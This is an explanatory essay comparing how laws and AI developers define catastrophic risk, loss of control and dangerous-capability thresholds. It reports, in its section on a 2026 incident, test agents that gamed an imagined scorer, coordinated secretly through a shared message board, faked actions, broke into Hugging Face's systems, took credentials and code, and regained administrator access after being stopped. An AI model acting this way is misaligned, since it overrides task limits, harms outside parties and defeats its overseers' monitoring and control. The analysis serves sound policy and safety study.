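Legislators and developers cannot wait to see whether a harm proves permanent, so they mostly set thresholds by deaths and monetary damage. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers "catastrophic risk" from the most advanced models. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet that act and the European Union's rules. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

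New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets almost the same threshold as California's act because Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over the bill with a text nearly identical to California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the resulting amendments on 27 March 2026, as AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* records. The amended definition, in the bill published by the New York State Senate, covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people. California's act also counts serious injuries, although OpenAI's summary mentions only deaths.

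OpenAI's other main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a much higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks would receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. To receive the closest tracking, a risk must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to put it right. A slow harm that society could still correct would not qualify, however large.

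Researchers set higher thresholds for deaths, though not always for money. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on the MIT survey, a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They answered anonymously over several rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where experts and skilled forecasters debated threats to humanity, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of all people (about 800 million today) within a five-year period. Grey and Segerie also use 10%, but they count people affected rather than people killed.

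The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets no such numbers. Any malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one person's death counts as a "serious incident". The Act's definition of systemic risk covers significant effects of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, if those effects can spread at scale. The effects can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

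| Source | Term | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property or the environment, with no amount given | Also covers serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk in the EU sense | No number | No number | Significant effect on the EU market that can spread at scale |
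| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Single incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Single incident |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | For the closest tracking, harm must be instantaneous or irremediable |
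| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation also counts |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Catastrophe | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people | None | Deaths occur within a five-year period |
| Grey and Segerie | Catastrophic risk | About 800 million people affected | None | Recovery remains possible |
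| Ord | Existential catastrophe | No number | None | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential |

The conditions in the last column can matter as much as the numbers. A fraud that took $10,000 from each of 200,000 people would cost them $2 billion, but it might fall outside the two state acts if each theft counted as a separate incident. If an AI model had caused the $5 billion CrowdStrike failure in a way the acts cover, a court might have had to decide whether a cancelled flight counts as a loss of property.

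"Affected" is the loosest condition. Grey and Segerie cite the 1918 influenza pandemic as a historical catastrophe. It killed 50 to 100 million people, roughly 3% to 6% of the world's population, so it meets their threshold of a tenth of humanity only if "affected" includes people who fell ill and recovered. It would not have met the forecasting tournament's threshold. Some of Grey and Segerie's AI examples also seem to fall short of their own threshold, such as a cyberattack that cripples a single nation's financial system, because very few nations contain a tenth of the world's population.

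### One word, a factor of 16 million

The forecasting tournament's threshold of 800 million deaths is 16 million times the state acts' threshold of 50. People who agree about how likely each outcome is can therefore give very different estimates of "catastrophic risk". Suppose two forecasters both believe that, over the next decade, there is a 20% chance of an AI incident that kills more than 50 people and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 800 million. If a journalist asks each for the probability of an AI catastrophe, the one who uses the definition in California's act will say 20% and the one who uses the tournament's will say 0.1%. The journalist may then wrongly report a deep split between optimists and pessimists.

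The sources also rank the names of the levels differently. If an AI-assisted attack killed 5,000 people and did little other damage, the death toll would be a hundred times the state acts' threshold for a catastrophe. The attack would be "severe" under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and in the Delphi study, where that level extends up to a million deaths. It would be far too small to count in the tournament.

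Both ends of the range are reasonable because the thresholds serve different purposes. California's threshold determines which dangers a developer has to plan for. If it were 800 million deaths, a company could ignore an attack that might kill a million people. But a threshold of 50 deaths, which a single airliner crash can exceed, is of little use to a forecaster who wants to know whether civilisation will survive. Comparing two estimates therefore requires checking their definitions first.

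### Dollars and deaths

Most of these definitions pair a number of deaths with a sum of money and treat either as sufficient. Dividing the money by the deaths gives an implied exchange rate. In SB 53, it is $1 billion divided by 50, or $20 million per death or serious injury. In the Delphi study, it is $100 billion divided by a million, or $100,000 per death. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives only rough amounts, hundreds of billions of dollars and thousands of people, which imply about $100 million per person, a thousand times the Delphi rate.

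The dollar amount equated with each casualty also changes within the Delphi scale. Its "substantial" level covers 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million, about $1 million per casualty at either end. The upper limit of "severe" is a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. As the paper describes the levels, a $50 billion loss fits none of them, because "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts above $100 billion.

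The drafters probably chose round numbers for each kind of harm separately, so it would be unfair to conclude that anyone involved thinks a life is worth $10,000. The rates still determine which condition an event meets first. Under the Delphi conditions, any disaster that does more than $100,000 of damage for each person it kills will meet the money condition first. If only its deaths were counted, an attack that killed 900,000 people would rank below a financial failure that cost $110 billion and killed nobody. In reality the attack would almost certainly cost more than $100 billion too, and so count as catastrophic.

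The Delphi experts' probabilities of catastrophe may therefore largely reflect expensive events rather than deadly ones, and many of the experts may not have been rating the chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm over others, for example because financial losses were easier to quantify.

### Harms that resist counting

A government that used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove might kill few people and damage no property, so it would not meet the death or damage conditions in the California and New York acts. But if its rule became worldwide and permanent, that would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. Grey and Segerie similarly treat AI-enabled authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as catastrophic, and a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential.

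The Delphi study's catastrophic level includes "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", where lock-in means that the regime becomes permanent. A loss of just over $100 billion falls in the same level. Two experts could therefore have recorded the same 10% probability when one had permanent tyranny in mind and the other a very expensive outage.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions of each level may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, a single level contains harms that differ a hundredfold in severity. They also warn that small changes to the descriptions could move some risks above or below the 10% probability they use as a reference point. They used the scale anyway because they needed a common measure for very different harms, and they adapted the best one they could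 find.

Converting harm into deaths more carefully would not settle the matter, because people disagree about how bad an unfree world would be. The EA Forum's entry on dystopias describes how Ord classifies them by how many of their inhabitants want them. Almost nobody wants an undesired dystopia, a few people impose an enforced one on the rest, and most inhabitants want a desired one. A survey of public satisfaction in a desired dystopia might find nothing wrong. An outsider who calls that world a catastrophe has to claim that its inhabitants are mistaken about their own lives. Careful people could agree on every fact about such a society and still put it at opposite ends of the scale.

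One way around this is to report deaths, money, lost freedoms and the expected time to recovery separately. This would show how a 500-year tyranny differs from a $100 billion outage. But to help a legislator choose which of 24 risks to tackle first, as Saeri and colleagues set out to do, someone still has to decide how many dollars or deaths a century of freedom is worth.

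## When does unwanted behaviour by an AI system become loss of control?

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to tidy a database, and the agent spends an hour copying files to an outside server that nobody authorised it to use. An engineer notices and shuts it down, and it stays shut down. Some definitions would count that hour as loss of control. Others cover only cases in which nobody has a clear way to stop the agent. Laws and company policies that use the phrase differ on this point, so people can disagree about whether the same incident was a loss of control.

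### An hour or for good?

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which accompanies the AI Act, defines loss of control as risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same wording and adds examples, such as a model evading the controls of its developer or user, or autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

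The words "reliably" and "or" make this definition broad. The engineer could shut the agent down, but she could not reliably direct it, and losing one of the three abilities is enough. Neither document sets a minimum duration, so on a literal reading an hour is long enough under both. However, both documents are about large-scale risks. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk in the EU sense, which requires a significant impact on the EU market. It concludes that the Code's drafters probably did not mean to include minor disobedience. OpenAI's framework addresses severe harm, so a brief theft of files would be the right kind of event but usually far too small to qualify.

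The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, sets a much higher threshold for loss of control. The 2025 edition describes systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". According to ASIS International, the 2026 edition also describes a system beyond anyone's control, and warns that regaining control could be expensive or perhaps impossible. The hour does not count under this definition, because the engineer could easily have stopped the agent. A system that people could stop only after months of costly work might count.

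Computer Weekly reports that the 2026 edition describes AI systems as not yet capable of causing loss of control. That judgement makes sense under Bengio and colleagues' definition, but it would be hard to defend under a literal reading of the EU's definition, because AI systems already sometimes disobey their users.

Other definitions are even broader or narrower. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which could describe a single wrong step. The Gladstone Action Plan, a set of proposals on AI security, applies the term only to systems that escape all human efforts to contain their impact. Usage in other industries offers little help. In aviation, for example, Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" can mean a departure from the intended flight path, which a pilot might correct within seconds.

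### Grading what happened

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose degrees of loss of control instead of a single dividing line. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 were detailed enough for them to estimate the economic cost.

They grade these scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt, which involves both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set in motion. If an agent releases a computer virus, for example, shutting down the agent does not stop the virus. The result is three degrees:

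- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. In one example, a coding agent deleted a company's database after receiving instructions to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can eventually do so.
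- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation, which they do not consider loss of control, and bounded loss of control at a cost of about $1.4 billion. They based this figure on a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, and adjusted that threshold for inflation. Eight of their 12 scenarios are bounded loss of control and four are strict.

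Their chart gives each event a score out of 100, calculated as 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion). An event that costs $1.4 billion scores 62, and the maximum of $550 trillion scores 100. The larger event costs about 390,000 times as much, so a score of 62 doesn't mean the smaller one is 62% as bad. The logarithmic scale allows both to fit on one chart, but makes them look much closer in cost than they are.

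A more serious problem is that Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. They acknowledge this and say the two are roughly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted. But the chart then has only one independent measurement, so an event can't score high on persistence and low on severity. The chart can't represent, for example, an agent that copied itself onto thousands of computers and then did almost nothing, which would do little damage but be very hard to stop.

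The case for excluding deviation is also weak. Stix and colleagues rely partly on the fact that all 12 scenarios were above the $1.4 billion boundary, with the least costly at $30 billion. But people who write scenarios about AI naturally choose disasters, so the absence of smaller incidents doesn't show that they fall outside loss of control. Stix and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that a phrase that describes both an unwanted purchase and human extinction is of little use to someone planning for emergencies.

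They admit that the boundaries are inexact and that control may be lost so gradually that nobody can say when it happened. A small deviation might be an early stage of something worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also expects loss of control to emerge gradually. At the highest of its levels, corrective measures are ineffective, the harm is large-scale, and there are few options for containment.

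### Grading what a model could do

OpenAI's framework also has three grades for loss of control, but they describe abilities, not events.

| Tier | Skill and independence | Awareness and concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of human experts | Shows basic awareness of its situation when testers draw it out; deceives only in narrow cases where a prompt strongly encourages it |
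| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade many methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for risks related to AI self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. Each tier combines skill with concealment, so some models are hard to place. For example, the descriptions don't make clear whether a model would belong in Tier 1 or Tier 2 if it matched an expert programmer but wrote down every rule it planned to break.

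A model can rank very differently on a scale of abilities than on a scale of outcomes. A mediocre agent with access to a bank's payment system might misdirect $3 billion before anyone could stop it. Its abilities would put it in Tier 1, but the event would be large enough to count as bounded loss of control. A Tier 3 model that runs on an isolated computer and follows every instruction would have the highest grade for ability, but it would have caused no event to rank on the outcome scale.

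The difference lies in what people have connected each model to and allow it to do. Stix and colleagues therefore advise governments and companies to limit an AI system's access and permissions before researchers agree on which abilities are dangerous. Scales based on abilities and scales based on harm are both still useful. Developers have to choose safeguards before anything has gone wrong, when they can judge only abilities, while incident responders need to know how much harm is under way and whether it is spreading.

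### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day. Wijk and Cotra are at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

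The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions ruled out other methods. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity so it could measure the models' full ability.

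Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not lead to the flag. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%).

Tens of thousands of agents worked on the test at once, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July some of them began leaving messages in a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents used the main message board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the 198 that no model had solved.

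Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. In their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject flags calculated this way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive the imagined scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group.

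This work led them to Hugging Face, and on 11 July they gained access to its internal systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI says the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The two reports disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many had already decided that their tasks were impossible and that there was no solution to steal. This explanation fits the messages better, but it is not certain, because Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They warn that the model made errors and often adopted the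 viewpoint of the agents it was studying. Neither report suggests that the agents set out to damage Hugging Face.

Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended these agents' runs, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. It investigated after an alert on 19 July about suspicious activity in its own systems, found the connection the next day, and stopped the test. It later shut down the family of research models that had driven most of the attack.

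### Accident, misalignment, cyberattack or loss of control?

The incident was an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broad sense, because OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks and nobody there wanted an attack on another company. This suggests fixing the test by removing the broken tasks and limiting how long agents can work on the rest, since OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the message board. But "accident" fits poorly if it means harm that neither a person nor an AI system aimed at. The agents were trying to break in, even if damage was not their purpose. The incident was also not a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, which requires that the system not know it will cause harm. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

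That finding is good evidence of misalignment. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) also calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour to training. In one case, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward for a correct answer. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the main model. The remedy is to stop rewarding such shortcuts and to monitor what agents write as they reason.

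According to an essay in Breakthrough Journal, misalignment is an incoherent idea because people call a model misaligned both when it obeys an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to hack a website. This objection applies to loose uses of the word, but not to Grey and Segerie's scheme, which classifies helping a terrorist on request as misuse and only hacking against instructions as misalignment.

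For Hugging Face, the incident was a cyberattack. Intruders used other people's credentials, entered private systems and took data. The company had to replace its credentials and fix the security gaps whether the intruder was a criminal or a program taking a test. But the incident was not misuse, because no person intended the attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This matters for prevention because threats of prosecution may deter a criminal but would not have deterred these agents.

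Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. It failed to direct the agents reliably, which counts as loss of control under its own definition and the EU's. The agents also evaded its controls and took private data, both of which match OpenAI's examples. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, OpenAI did not lose control, because it had a clear way to regain it and did so once it understood what was happening.

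This case falls between these two answers. OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time, but that was of little use for the 11 days after the message board appeared, when it did not know that it needed to. Even after it knew, the shutdown took time. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything that used the family of research models, then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

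The loss-of-control label is therefore useful for identifying remedies that developers could overlook under the other labels. A developer needs a complete list of the models it is running, monitoring that the agents cannot alter, and clear rules on when staff must stop a test. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff had investigated an alert and found agents in an earlier ExploitGym run using the shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

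### Where the incident falls on each scale

The incident looks like a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale if it is judged by cost. Nothing in OpenAI's description of the damage suggests losses near $1.4 billion, and the company says that its customers' data and its products were unaffected. But Stix and colleagues also describe deviations as simple to stop at little or no cost, which is not true here. OpenAI had to rebuild a cluster of computers, disable 311 file stores that agents had used for messages, and remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

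Stopping individual agents did not end the problem either. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. The incident was therefore more persistent than severe, which the chart can't show because it uses one cost estimate for both.

The case is no easier to classify under OpenAI's tiers. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software and kept working for days, which suggests skill well above Tier 1. They were much less skilled at concealment. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the records contained actions the agents had faked, but the fakes they saw were small, obvious tests. The agents also openly described their attempts at deception in their reasoning, and OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors read.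 The agents went unnoticed for days, but they did not show that they could defeat careful monitoring, which Tier 2 requires.

The tiers also describe what one model can do, whereas much of this was done by agents working together. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents reached some milestones together that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. They add that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped overall, since it sometimes broke down into conflict. Testing one agent at a time might still have underestimated what more than a thousand could do together.

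### Poor security or unwanted goals?

Sceptics see such incidents mainly as careless engineering. The essay in Breakthrough Journal describes a cycle of frightening reports about AI agents followed by "debunkings" that blame bad programming, bad security or both. Its authors say they have no special expertise in AI. They accept that training had rewarded cheating, but they also emphasise the impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets, poorly secured test environment and disabled safeguards. They argue that every prominent incident involved models in training or in tests designed to push them to their limits, and compare this to test flights, which are supposed to reveal weaknesses before passengers board.

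There is good evidence for part of this view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test using the software and instructions it gives its customers. In these preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. The same models can evidently behave very differently in a different setting.

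But bad security doesn't explain why the agents were looking for a way out. Stronger barriers would have kept them inside, where they would have gone on searching. Even with weak barriers, there would have been no attack if the agents had reported that their tasks were impossible and stopped. The incident needed both the weak barriers and the agents' persistence, and removing either might have prevented it. OpenAI's own explanation combines the two causes, listing the impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the messages that drew other agents away from their work.

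Events just before the attack show the limits of relying on security alone. On 5 and 6 July, after an earlier group of agents had gained administrator access to the shared service, OpenAI revoked their credentials, blocked the route they had used and switched to a clean copy of the service. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to exchange messages. The repair was arguably incomplete, but a complete one would have required OpenAI to anticipate every possible route. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

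The problem also occurs outside one company's test environment. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. The agents that deleted a database and made an unwanted purchase were working for real users, although the harm was small.

Even the hundredfold improvement leaves a problem when a company runs very large numbers of agents. If 2% of agents would try to break into other systems under test conditions, and a safer setting reduces this to 0.02%, the number that try among 50,000 agents falls from 1,000 to 10. But a single agent started the message board that 1,200 eventually used.

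## How do developers and regulators set thresholds for dangerous capabilities?

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control describe what a model could do. Companies set similar tiers for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Each tier is a capability threshold, the point at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Legislators mostly rely on a cruder trigger, the amount of computing used to train a model.

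### Computing power, capability and risk

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the EU's threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold.

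A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can calculate the amount of compute before training begins, and a small company can be sure that the law does not cover it. But compute does not measure what a model learned, since training on poetry and training on genetics can take the same number of operations. Training methods also improve, so models below a fixed threshold gradually become more capable. OpenAI said in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before.

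A risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm that a developer or regulator will accept. It comes closest of any threshold to what people care about, but applying it requires estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how well the safeguards would hold. Researchers have poor figures for all three.

Most company frameworks therefore base their thresholds on capability. Developers can test a model's abilities before release, but not the behaviour of criminals. Linking an ability to a particular harm also helps them choose a safeguard. But the same ability can come with very different levels of risk, as in the cybercrime example.

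The three kinds of threshold often work together. Computing power determines which models a law covers, and capability determines when a company must add safeguards. The company then has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. This last step is the vaguest. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no probability. An online critic complains in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, although the framework does specify in advance which capabilities require the company to judge the remaining risk.

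### From a harm to a threshold

A developer sets a capability threshold by starting with a harm and working backwards. In the most developed example, biological terrorism, the harm is an attack that kills thousands of people, which is OpenAI's minimum for "severe harm".

The developer next writes a threat model, which specifies who might carry out the attack, what resources they have and what they would need to do. Suppose the attacker has some scientific training but no experience with dangerous organisms. In a very simplified model, this person has to find information, obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory and use the result. If the chances of success at these four stages are 90%, 50%, 2% and 50%, and the stages are independent, the chance of completing all of them is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.45%.

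These invented figures show why developers look for the step that stops most people. An AI model that supplied all the information would raise the first chance to 100%, but the overall chance only to 0.5%. A model that coached the person through the laboratory work and raised that chance from 2% to 20% would multiply the overall chance by ten, to 4.5%. A threshold based on laboratory coaching would therefore apply strict safeguards to the model that increases the risk far more, while one based on supplying information would trigger them for very little benefit.

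The developer then describes the ability that would remove the obstacle. OpenAI's lower biological threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI uses "counterfactual" to mean compared with what the novice could have done with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year prevents small improvements from adding up unnoticed. If ten successive models each raised a novice's chances of success by a fifth, none would look alarming compared with the one before, but together they would multiply the chances by about six (1.2¹⁰).

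Developers cannot ethically test a model by having it help a novice make a weapon, so they use substitutes. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making and using a weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and include questions about solving laboratory problems. OpenAI also checks whether a model can use relevant tools, such as by ordering supplies online. It runs the tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker might find a way past refusals. For its automated tests, it decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold.

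Finally, the developer attaches safeguards to each threshold. A model that reaches OpenAI's lower biological threshold needs protection against theft during development and against misuse before outsiders can use it. OpenAI lists different safeguards for malicious users and misaligned models.

Each step depends on the ones before it. If the threat model identifies the wrong obstacle, a company can run excellent tests of an ability that makes little difference. A written exam in biology, for example, would be a poor guide to a model's danger if most would-be attackers fail because they lack practical skill.

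### From a known weapon to a new one

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, each set two levels for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic publishes its levels in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. It calls these levels CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

| | Help with known weapons | Help with new weapons |
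|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | High: enables people with a basic technical background to create known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human intervention |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain weapons with serious potential for catastrophe, and to deploy them | Can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons with potential for catastrophe |

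The first level mainly concerns how often attacks happen. Many more people have a science degree than a weapons specialist's skills, so a model that helps novices increases the number of possible attackers. OpenAI expects this to make attacks with existing threats more frequent. The second level concerns how severe an attack could be. OpenAI warns that if more people could create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents, millions could die, and society would have few safeguards available.

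The two levels therefore measure different abilities, and a model could reach the higher one without reaching the lower one. A specialised program for designing biological molecules might greatly help an expert but be useless to a novice who cannot interpret its results. A developer that assumed models always reach the lower level first might not test such a program for the higher one.

The companies' thresholds also cover different parts of the task. OpenAI's High threshold requires only that a novice be able to create the weapon, while Anthropic's equivalent includes deploying it. A model that helped a novice make a weapon but not deploy it could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's.

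Anthropic has already changed its view of what keeps experts from making the most destructive weapons. In April, version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the higher threshold at a model that could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. By July, the threshold covered weapons with potential consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the model had to be able to "functionally substitute" for rare specialists. A model meets this test if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading experts if the team had only the best AI models of 2023.

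Anthropic (2026) says it revised the threshold in May to match the threat model of concern more closely. The new wording defines the obstacle more precisely, as the lack of a specialist's knowledge. This makes the threshold harder to meet in some cases and easier in others. A model that saved an expert team months of work without replacing any specialist might have met only the April threshold, while one that replaced a specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would meet only the July threshold.

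### High and Critical

OpenAI uses its two levels in other areas too. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, because it might be stolen or do harm inside the company even if customers can't use it.

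In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the obstacles that limit the scale of attacks, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model reaches Critical if, with suitable tools but without human intervention, it can find flaws unknown to defenders and develop working exploits for them across many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and execute entirely new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company placed its first model at this level on 1 September 2026.

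The cyber threshold also matters for the rest of the framework, because a model that could break out of its test environment or defeat monitoring might prevent OpenAI from tracking any other danger. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before a model at High in cybersecurity is used at large scale inside the company. The online critic worries that this relies too heavily on the cyber threshold, since no other High threshold in the framework's main table requires these safeguards. OpenAI does list a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response for any model at High, but under a heading for areas still in research.

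OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework turns these levels into legal tiers. It uses three tiers for cyber offence and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the top two largely repeat High and Critical. Tier 1 covers models that offer little more than public sources do, though these models can still give criminals meaningful technical help with known methods of attack.

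### Speeding up AI research

Both companies also set thresholds for AI systems that speed up AI research, out of concern that new dangers could appear faster than people can find and control them. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if, compared with 2024, it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks if it took 20, for example) and keep up that pace for several months.

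Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably relate to automated research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Because these gains multiply, doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. A threefold speed-up could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which is fivefold.

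Anthropic also made its threshold harder to meet between April and July. The newer version requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has observed without much help from AI. Further acceleration must also seem likely, whereas the earlier version required only that it be possible. Tightening a definition as models approach it invites suspicion. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models, which makes the change less suspicious.

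### What a threshold obliges a company to do

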